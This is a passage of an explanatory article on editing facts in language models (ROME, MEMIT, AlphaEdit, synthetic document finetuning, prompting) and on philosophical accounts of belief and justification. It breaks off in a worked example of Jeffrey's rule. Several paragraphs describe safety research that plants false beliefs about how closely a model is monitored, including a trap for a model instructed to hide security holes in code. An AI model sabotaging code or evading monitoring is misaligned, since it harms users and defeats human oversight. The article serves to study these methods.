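# Knowledge editing and unsupported beliefs in language models: what consistency tests, probes and self-reports show

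## How facts are inserted into a language model

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model has learned about a specific fact without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It generates text by repeatedly choosing a token, appending it and computing the probabilities again. A model trained on enough ordinary text will complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". After a successful edit, the same model completes it with "Paris".

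Researchers first wanted such edits to keep models up to date, because retraining a large model every time a fact changes, such as who runs a company, costs too much. Safety researchers have since found other uses. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) lists several: teaching a model wrong information about dangerous topics to replace its hazardous knowledge, misleading an untrustworthy model about how closely people monitor it, and planting a fact that would lead such a model to reveal that it is untrustworthy. In each case the inserted fact, the claim that the edit aims to make the model accept, is deliberately false. These uses work only if the model treats the inserted fact much as it treats a learned fact, one it acquired from its ordinary training data.

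Wang and colleagues define belief loosely, in terms of behaviour: a model believes a fact if what it says and does fits that fact across many different situations. They add that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. A model might also act on an inserted fact without representing it internally as true. Even if it does both, it might not be able to tell where the fact came from.

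*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief depth" to mean how far an inserted fact behaves like a learned one. It compares three families of methods. Mechanistic editing computes a change to chosen weights, synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on machine-written documents, and prompting puts the claim into the text the model reads. The families differ in which part of the system they alter and in the grounds they give the model for the new claim.

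### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in large matrices. They stay fixed after training and are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes when it passes an input through those matrices, so they vary with the input.

Current language models are for the most part transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a running vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds two contributions to it:

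$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. The term $a^{l}$ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^{l}$ comes from the feed-forward module (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, since every module reads from it and adds to it. The vector that a middle layer adds at the word "Needle" is still one term in the sum when a later attention module reads from that word's position to predict the name of a city.

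Finetuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does this with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original matrices and trains a pair of smaller matrices for each one, whose product the network adds to the original. At rank 32, the first matrix in each pair has 32 columns and the second has 32 rows, so the pair has far fewer numbers to train than the full matrix.

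Training puts facts into a model's weights without recording their sources. In each training step, the network predicts the next tokens of some passages, an algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and every weight changes slightly. After the step, only these changes remain, added to a very large number of others in the same matrices. When a model learns that the Space Needle is in Seattle, nothing in this procedure records whether the fact came from an encyclopedia or a forum post. The model can also learn that encyclopedias place the Space Needle in Seattle, but that is a separate association and doesn't link the first to its source. Whether fainter statistical traces of a fact's history survive in the weights is an empirical question.

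Editors also lack a list of everything a given matrix already stores, which would help them add a new fact without changing old ones. They use a statistical summary instead, the matrix $C$ introduced below.

### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Mechanistic editing starts from a hypothesis about where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). They then use a procedure called causal tracing to find the activations that carry the fact. They run the model three times, the first time normally. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which obscures which landmark the sentence is about and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third, they keep the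 noise but restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state matters for recalling the fact.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules. Restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same position. These results led to the hypothesis that feed-forward modules in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it.

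Why would a feed-forward module do that? Its computation has two steps:

$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,x), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

The vector $x$ is the module's input from the residual stream. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands it into a vector that is typically four times as long, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry. The second matrix, $W_{proj}$, turns the result back into a vector of the original size.

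*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost the same arithmetic as a key-value memory, a kind of lookup table. It conjectured that each unit of the expanded vector has a key, which responds to some pattern in the input text, and a value, which represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The module's output is then a sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading, giving the same formula and describing the layer as a knowledge retrieval module.

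Meng and colleagues take a coarser view, treating the whole expanded vector $k$ as a single key and the whole output as its value $v$. A matrix can then store many such pairs. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, the best matrix $W$ is the one that makes $WK$ as close as possible to $V$. $W$ stores the pairs approximately, and they all share the same entries.

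### One edit with ROME

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, adds one pair to that store. Let $k_*$ be the key for the subject and $v_*$ the value that should now come out. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. The problem has a closed solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

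- $W$ is the old second matrix, $W_{proj}$, of one chosen layer.
- $C = KK^{T}$ summarises which directions ordinary keys point in. Since nobody can list the real keys, Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value that the editor wants and the value that the old matrix gives.
- $\Lambda$ is that gap, scaled by a single number so that the update comes out at the right size.
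- The superscript $T$ turns a column into a row.

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as intended, because the denominator cancels. The name comes from the update, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes as a column vector times a row vector, and which therefore has rank one.

The formula also shows why edits have side effects. For any other key $k$, the output moves in the same direction as the edit, by an amount that depends on how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. If, for simplicity, $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, a landmark whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with the Space Needle's gets a tenth of the shift from Seattle to Paris, and one with a dot product of 0.8 gets four fifths. The actual $C^{-1}$ reduces these side effects by giving less weight to directions that many keys share, so that the edit relies on what is distinctive about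 the subject.

In the Space Needle edit, the subject is "The Space Needle", the relation is "is located in the city of", the old object is "Seattle" and the new object is "Paris".

The editor first computes the key by running the model on the subject preceded by each of 50 short random openings (2 to 10 tokens long) and averaging the expanded vector at the subject's last token. Averaging makes the key less dependent on the text before the subject.

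The editor then computes the value, still without changing any weights. It treats the module's output at that token as a free vector and adjusts it step by step until the model gives "Paris" a high probability after the prompt. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model describes the Space Needle as.

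The last step puts $k_*$ and $v_*$ into the formula and overwrites the matrix in one layer.

The key represents the subject alone, and the relation enters only through the value. Edits therefore work in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" is a separate association and needs its own edit.

The success of such edits does not prove where the model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's default layer (layer 6 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights) from causal tracing results, and they take the quality of the edits as confirmation that they found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions that inference, citing "surprising differences" in its subtitle between where tracing locates a fact and how editing behaves. An edit can work by overriding a fact downstream of where it is stored, so ROME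 is better evidence of what can be written into a layer than of what was there before.

### Thousands of edits: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT, which *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still takes as the representative of its type. MEMIT gives up the exact constraint. It stacks the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the new values into $M_1$, and asks for the weights that minimise the total squared error over old and new pairs together. The old matrix $W_0$ is by assumption already the best fit for the old pairs, so subtracting the equation that it satisfies from the equation for the new matrix leaves one in the change alone:

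$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

$R$ contains the differences between the wanted and current values. $C_0$ corresponds to ROME's $C$ multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ (typically 15,000), which sets how heavily the old associations are weighted relative to the new ones. A larger $\lambda$ means smaller edits and less damage.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce the new object. It then updates the layers in order, each closing part of the remaining gap between the current layer 8 state and that target. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of the rest, and so on until layer 8 closes what remains. Each update changes the input to the layers above, so the method recomputes the activations after every step.

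Problems appear when edits are made one after another instead of in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 edits one by one to GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse as edits accumulated. Earlier edits were also lost, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

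Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, trace this to the way earlier methods trade the error on new facts against the error on old ones, with more weight on the new. AlphaEdit removes this trade-off by restricting the edit to directions that old keys do not use. These directions make up a null space. For example, if all the old keys lay flat on a floor, a change that responded only to height would leave their outputs exactly as they were.

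To find them, Fang and colleagues take 100,000 triples from Wikipedia, collect the corresponding keys in a matrix $K_0$, and decompose $K_0K_0^{T}$ into its principal directions. They keep the directions along which the keys hardly vary and build from them a projection matrix $P$, which strips from any vector everything except its components along those directions. It follows that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and hence that $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$: for the sampled keys, the edited layer gives the same output as before. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits and $I$ for the identity matrix, the update becomes

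$$\Delta_{AlphaEdit} = R\,K_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1}$$

In code the difference from MEMIT comes to about one line, and $P$ needs computing only once per model.

This guarantee is only approximate. In real models hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its eigenvalue (a measure of how much the keys extend along it) is below 0.01. The guarantee also covers old facts only to the extent that the Wikipedia sample resembles them.

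### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

Researchers who study mechanistic editing have settled on three main scores. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used to make the edit. Generalization measures whether it also gives that answer when the prompt is reworded, for instance as "Which city is home to the Space Needle?" Specificity measures whether facts that should not change stay the same, such as the locations of other landmarks in Seattle.

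The exact definitions depend on the test set. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. Each contains a false statement to insert, two paraphrases of it, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old object is true. An edit counts as effective if the model afterwards gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the paraphrases. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the inserted one.

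These criteria are lenient. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 2 percent and "Seattle" 1 percent would pass, so Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities. An older question-answering dataset, zsRE, has a stricter test of efficacy, which requires the new object to be the model's top prediction. But it tests specificity on a randomly chosen unrelated fact, where damage is least likely to show.

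| Model and method (CounterFact) | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, finetuning on the single statement | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, one edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| LLaMA3 (8B), unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| LLaMA3 (8B), ROME, 2,000 edits in sequence | 64.40 | 61.42 | 49.44 |
| LLaMA3 (8B), MEMIT, 2,000 edits in sequence | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
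| LLaMA3 (8B), AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits in sequence | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |

The GPT-2 XL figures come from Meng and colleagues, and the LLaMA3 figures from Fang and colleagues. Efficacy alone is a poor measure of an edit, because finetuning on a single sentence reaches 100 percent but leaves the model wrong about most neighbouring subjects. ROME's advantage is that it keeps answers about those neighbours nearly intact, but only for an isolated edit. AlphaEdit holds up far better over a long sequence of edits, but its specificity still ends more than 20 points below that of the unedited model, even though its algebra is meant to preserve the model's outputs for the sampled keys.

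MEMIT also does well when edits come in a single batch. Meng and colleagues used it to write 10,000 real-world facts from zsRE into GPT-J and measured 96.7 percent efficacy and 89.7 percent on paraphrases, while specificity fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. With ROME, which applied the same facts one after another, efficacy was 21.0 percent.

Two further measures detect models that an edit has broken. Fluency drops when the model's text becomes repetitive. For example, one of ROME's competitors produced "medicine medicine medicine". Consistency compares the model's text about the subject with reference texts about things that share the new property.

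Generalization in this sense covers only other wordings of the same question. A model could score perfectly on it and still place the Space Needle in the United States. Different tests are needed to check whether related answers change along with the edited one.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Most of what people believe does not fit well into a triple. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, has consequences for orbits, tides and the length of the year, and editing one association addresses none of them. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) inserts the claim along with details of a world in which it is true. It does this by training the model on text, which is how the model learned everything else.

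Wang and colleagues start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. One of their examples gives wrong instructions for baking cakes, such as preheating the oven to 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350 and using frozen butter. The context can also settle questions that the claim leaves open. Slocum and colleagues give the example of inverse-cube gravity, for which the context can specify whether the length of the year changes or some mechanism preserves it.

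Wang and colleagues draw a list of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, a language model proposes types of document where the fact might naturally appear, such as textbooks, news articles or academic papers. It turns each type into more specific ideas, writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and revises every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the rest. Wang and colleagues at first attributed a substantial gain in belief to the revision step, but corrected this in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so revision was mostly repairing drafts that contradicted that context. With the bug fixed, revision has a smaller benefit.

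The model is finetuned on the documents as if they were additional pretraining data. It learns to predict their tokens one after another, with no questions and answers. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog likewise uses "SDF" for training on documents in the style of pretraining text and "supervised finetuning" for training on transcripts in chat format. The distinction affects what a test can show, because training on a chat transcript in which the assistant states the false fact would teach the model the answer that the evaluator later looks for. If the model is instead finetuned only on documents about commercial ovens, and the chat assistant afterwards recommends 450 degrees, it has carried the claim over from one kind of text to another.

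Slocum and colleagues use LoRA to train models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They include the web pages because a model trained only on documents about cakes tends to bring up cakes when nobody asked. They also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document. The training procedure leaves the tag out when it computes the error, so the model doesn't learn to write it. The model can still learn to associate the tag with the documents, which makes it less likely to bring up their content elsewhere.

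The method varies with the purpose. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, reports the opposite problem. The models could recite the inserted fact when asked directly but took no account of it in the tasks the researchers cared about. So they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages too. They used about 9,600 longer documents, totalling roughly the same 20 million tokens, and LoRA at rank 32.

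Training a model on machine-written text can cause problems. At one point the name "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times across Apollo's documents, and the researchers had to add a list of things to avoid to the writing model's instructions. Some finetuned models also failed to end their answers and continued into random tokens, which happened in 2 to 10 percent of one model's responses. Wang and colleagues found only minimal effects on general capabilities, but Apollo's researchers saw performance fall on two standard benchmarks, so the side effects probably depend on the model and on which safeguards are kept.

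How hard it is to insert a fact depends on what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues sort their test facts into four classes by plausibility. The most plausible are events after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data end, because nothing in those data contradicts them. One example is Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The second class is false events from before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The third is subtle falsehoods, which sound right but on closer inspection conflict with what the model has learned, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The fourth is egregious falsehoods, which directly contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law.

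Comparing SDF with mechanistic editing on such material requires converting the material, because AlphaEdit expects a subject and a pair of objects. Slocum and colleagues break each universe context into single-sentence claims and have a language model rewrite each claim in that form, for example "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", with 350F as the old object and 450F as the new. AlphaEdit then makes many small edits, while SDF trains on a collection of documents. A poor result for AlphaEdit in that comparison therefore reflects partly the method and partly the conversion.

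### Prompting

The simplest way to make a model use a new fact is to state it in the input. Developers usually do this in the system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and describes the assistant's role and circumstances. This doesn't change the model's weights. The fact exists only in the activations, which the attention modules can use while the model writes its answer. When the prompt is removed, the model goes back to its old answer.

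During a prompted conversation, the prompt gives one temperature, while the model's weights still make the other more likely. To test prompting at its strongest, Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, write 20 system prompts for each fact, making each as convincing as possible. They kept the one that produced the most belief on a separate test.

Wang and colleagues built a trap for a model instructed to hide security holes in code. They used SDF to insert the false claim that human reviewers always skip code under a comment telling them to ignore it, hoping the model would mark its own sabotage with such comments. This worked some of the time, but so did putting the claim in the system prompt, and they call SDF "overkill" for this case. They expect the two methods to differ in more realistic settings, where a model might disregard statements in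 the prompt that it takes to be false.

### What the methods supply in place of evidence

None of these procedures gives the model a reason to think that the inserted fact is true. A mechanistic edit supplies only a target string. The Space Needle edit favours Paris over other cities only because the editor chose "Paris" as the output to make probable. The procedure would be the same for "Oslo", and it was the same for the 10,000 true facts that MEMIT wrote into GPT-J, so an edit supports a true fact no better than a false one.

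Editing a fact also doesn't supply the related facts that would fit with it. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine and named the physician Joseph Lister as a collaborator. They list this as a limitation of the method, since even after a successful edit, the model will "guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence".

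SDF supplies a large amount of testimony, but the 40,000 documents agree only because they were all generated from one universe context. A person who found the same baking temperature in textbooks, news reports and academic papers would have good grounds for accepting it, because so many writers are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. The training procedure has no step that checks whether documents share a source. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data by how often a claim occurs and how trustworthy its sources look. A document generator can repeat a claim any number of times and present it in sources that look trustworthy. Wang and colleagues found that their synthetic documents were comparable to real ones, and sometimes better, at teaching models about true events after the knowledge cutoff.

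A prompt supplies an instruction, or at most an assertion with supporting arguments. Prompting is the only insertion method that leaves the origin of the claim visible. Because the text is in the input, the model can quote it, weigh it against the answer its weights would otherwise produce, or treat it as a role to play.

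## Theory: what would make an inserted fact a supported belief

People can believe a claim without having a reason for it, out of habit or wishful thinking, so philosophers ask separately whether someone holds a belief and what supports it. Both questions apply to an edited model. It might not believe the inserted fact, or it might believe it as firmly as anything it learned in training and still have nothing that supports it.

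### Belief as behaviour and belief as representation

One philosophical tradition identifies beliefs by what they lead a system to do. Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that a system believes something if attributing that belief to it, along with other beliefs and some goals, reliably predicts its behaviour. For example, people predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed a threat to its queen. On this view, an edited model believes that cakes bake at 450 degrees if it has a stable disposition to act on that claim, such as by using 450 in recipes, in code for an oven and in estimates of a bakery's energy bill.

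Decision theorists made the behavioural view exact by means of bets. Suppose someone announces a probability $x$ for a claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is $p$, the payment they should expect is

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)(1-x^2) = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

which is highest when $x = p$. Honesty pays best, so the announced number shows what the person thinks.

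Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this fails with a language model, which can't receive money and may not have preferences at all. But researchers can read every activation in a model, change one and run the same input again from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for belief inside the network, as an internal marker of truth that helps to determine the output. They set four conditions, all of them matters of degree:

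- Accuracy: the marker mostly matches the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the probability axioms, covers combinations such as "P and Q", and stays the same when a sentence changes only in wording.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing text, so that flipping the marker from true to false makes the model perform worse.

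No single condition is enough, because a representation can meet it while tracking a property other than truth. On a list of well-known facts, a representation of whether most Westerners believe a sentence would be nearly as accurate as a representation of whether it is true, and nearly as coherent. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested classifiers that seemed to detect truth from a model's activations with more than 80 percent accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

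The accuracy requirement applies to the representation as a whole, so it does not rule out belief in an inserted falsehood. Once a marker has proved accurate on plain questions, researchers can use it to detect false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since whoever controls the training data could, like Descartes's demon, trick a model into very inaccurate beliefs that fit its evidence. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. But they allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on synthetic data, which include those edited by synthetic document finetuning.

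They leave open how beliefs ought to change over time, and hesitate to set any standard for changes that happen while the weights are changing, as they do in an edit. Their conditions can therefore help decide whether an edited model has a belief about ovens, but not whether it acquired that belief properly.

### The case against attributing beliefs

Some researchers think it is a mistake to say that language models know or believe things. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Predicting text about cities could likewise lead a network to represent where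 the cities are. The reply shows only that belief is possible. It also doesn't address the worry, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised in 2020, about whether a system trained only on text can refer to anything outside it.

A second doubt concerns whose beliefs an edit would change. Language models learn from text by many authors who disagree. Jacob Andreas proposed in 2022 that a model represents the views of whichever author it is currently imitating, so that "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an edit linking the Space Needle to Paris therefore doesn't specify which imitated author now believes it is there, and this might be one reason why edits fail to carry over from one context to another. They also consider that a model may be more like a database,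 which has no aim of being consistent, so contradictions among its entries would be the fault of the people who built it.

Chat models are harder to dismiss in this way. After pretraining, developers usually train them on human ratings of their answers, which rewards truthfulness and consistency to some extent. Hase and colleagues accept that such a model could have beliefs of its own, but nobody knows to what extent this training produces them. So when an edited model contradicts itself, the editing method may have failed, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may only be reproducing the mixture of views in its training text.

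Even if a model has beliefs, it is also unclear why a few steps of training on "The Space Needle is in Paris" would cause anything like a reconsideration of them. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text and never requires the model to revise its views as the world changes. However, Hase and colleagues cite one finding that, during finetuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative than from noisy ones.

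### The basing relation and beliefs without grounds

Epistemologists distinguish having a good reason for a belief from holding the belief for that reason. They call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most consider this link necessary for a justified belief but not sufficient, since the reason may be a bad one. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives two examples. Bobby believes he will see an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, which is a poor reason but still his reason for the belief. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons for them.

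A mechanistic edit is close to Jessie's lesion. The procedure explains why the model answers "Paris" but gives it no reason for the answer.

Something can cause a belief without being a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on himself, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but isn't his evidence for it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account that avoids this problem. On this account, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. The man would still believe that his leg hurt even if he learned that the woman wasn't Sylvia. The account suits language models because a researcher can alter one learned claim and check whether another changes with it. Nothing in the ROME procedure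 makes "Paris" depend on any other claim in this way.

Two thought experiments test whether a belief needs reasons at all if its source is reliable. In Laurence BonJour's, from 1980, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, in himself or in general. One day he comes to believe, without any accompanying image or feeling, that the President is in New York City. In Keith Lehrer's, from 1990, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it, which he accepts without knowing why they occur to him. BonJour concluded that Norman's belief is unjustified, and Lehrer that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though both men are right and would nearly always be right.

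Both cases are objections to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. In the simplest version of the theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. That would make Norman's belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out two replies. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by a mental list of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles the unreliable ones. Jack Lyons adds a condition for beliefs that don't come from inference: they must come from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints, as eyesight does. Readers of BonJour's story tend to imagine that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps through a "neurosurgical prank", and a power acquired that way would fail Lyons's condition.

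Mechanistic editing is almost literally a neurosurgical prank, and it would fail Lyons's condition. It would usually fail simple reliabilism too, because the procedure writes in whatever the editor chooses. The 10,000 true facts that MEMIT wrote into GPT-J are a harder case. If the process that produced them is described as "running MEMIT", it is no more likely to yield truths than falsehoods, but if it is described as "running MEMIT on facts from a checked list", it is highly reliable. Philosophers call this difficulty of deciding how to describe a process the generality problem, and Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts it among the main challenges to reliabilism. Even on the more generous description, the model is in Truetemp's position, because a reliable outside party put the belief there and the model has no evidence for it.

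### Learned facts and forgotten evidence

One objection is that learned facts are no better supported than inserted ones. A model that places the Space Needle in Seattle no longer has the passages it learned this from. Similarly, few people remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but it would be odd to call their belief unjustified.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued against "foundations" theories, which require people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief that has lost its justification. People generally can't remember their justifications, he wrote, and shouldn't try, since it would take too much effort. He preferred a "coherence" theory, which *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) describes as holding that a belief's pedigree does not matter. *Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram 1991) examines this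 form of argument, which infers that one method of revising beliefs is rational because the rival method is too hard. The argument applies only in part to language models. A developer could store and index every training document, which no human memory could do, but a model answering from its weights alone would have no access to the index.

Harman held that people can keep a belief after forgetting where it came from, but should give it up once they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good, as when they learn that it came from a bad source. By this standard, a model that discovered that someone had planted its fact about the Space Needle should give up that belief.

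Goldman used forgotten evidence to argue that a belief's history matters to whether it is justified. Sakuragi's *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* discusses Goldman's pair of cases, in which people hold the same remembered belief and have irreversibly forgotten where it came from. The original evidence was good in the first case and bad in the second. If only the first belief is justified, the difference must lie in the past. Philosophers who hold that justification depends entirely on the present can't explain the difference this way. They would also have to treat an inserted fact and a learned one alike if nothing in the model's current state set them apart. Experiments are needed to determine whether editing leaves recorded traces.

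Even when every source is forgotten, a learned fact has an advantage over an inserted one, because what the model learned depended on what was true. If the Space Needle had stood in Portland, newspapers and guidebooks would have placed it there and the model would have learned "Portland". Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge includes a condition of this kind, which Beddor calls sensitivity. It requires that if the claim were false, the person using the same method would not believe it. An edit fails this condition because the editor chose "Paris", and the model would complete the sentence with "Paris" wherever the tower stood.

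Models also tend to learn a fact together with related facts that support it. The training text that placed the Space Needle in Seattle also described the 1962 World's Fair, the monorail and the view of Mount Rainier. Those claims still support "Seattle" after training, when the model no longer has the text. An edit that changes only the location to "Paris" adds no comparable support.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either advantage. A popular myth can appear in thousands of web pages that copied one another, and a model that learns the myth would have learned it whatever the truth was, but it still learned the myth from testimony. The term "unsupported belief" is better reserved for a claim that a model treats as true although nothing it learned gives evidence for the claim and it didn't acquire the claim through ordinary learning. A mechanistic edit that contradicts the training data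 can produce such a belief, if it produces a belief at all.

### Whether invented documents count as evidence

Synthetic document finetuning is less like Jessie's lesion. A person who read 40,000 forged baking articles that all agreed would have plenty of evidence that cakes bake at 450 degrees. The evidence would be misleading, and most people would blame the forger rather than the reader.

Philosophers have argued over a more extreme version since the 1980s. In the "new evil demon" problem, a demon gives people experiences exactly like ordinary ones, but all of them are false. Many share the intuition that the victims' beliefs are as justified as anyone's, since everything looks the same to them. This is a problem for simple reliabilism, because perception in the demon's world is unreliable. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, reject the intuition. Williamson identifies a person's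 evidence with what the person knows, so the victims have less evidence than people in the ordinary world. On his view, the reader of the forgeries has at most the evidence that many articles give 450 degrees.

Finetuning rewards a model for predicting the words of each document. In principle it could succeed by learning only what such documents contain, just as a model can predict a novel without treating its plot as fact. A human reader also infers from "the textbooks give 450" that "450 is right", but the training objective doesn't require that inference in either finetuning or ordinary pretraining. So if encyclopedia articles count as evidence for the model's belief about Seattle, it is hard to see why synthetic textbooks shouldn't count as evidence for its belief about ovens.

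A model trained on these documents can also learn a set of claims that support one another, because the universe contexts that Slocum and colleagues used to generate them include corroborating reasoning. It is therefore more accurate to say that the model was given misleading evidence, and the inserted fact is not an unsupported belief in the full sense. Its history is still abnormal, because the documents would have given 450 degrees whatever the right temperature was.

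### Jeffrey's rule

Whatever its grounds, a new belief has consequences for others. The standard Bayesian account of learning is conditionalization: after becoming certain of $E$, a person should give every claim the probability that it previously had on the assumption that $E$ is true. Edits seldom make a claim certain, and Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. If the probability of $A$ changes to $q$, the new probability of another claim $B$ is

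$$P'(B) = P(B|A)\,q + P(B|\text{not }A)\,(1-q)$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the change, $P'$ is the probability after it, and $P(B|A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ is true. The rule follows from the law of total probability if we assume that the change affected the probability of $A$ but not the probability of $B$ given $A$ or given not-$A$.

Suppose $A$ is the claim that a certain man studied at a school of architecture and $B$ the claim that he works as an architect. Let $P(B|A)$ be 0.7 and $P(B|\text{not }A)$ be 0.3, with $A$ at first very unlikely, at 0.01. Then

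$$P(B) = 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99 = 0.304$$

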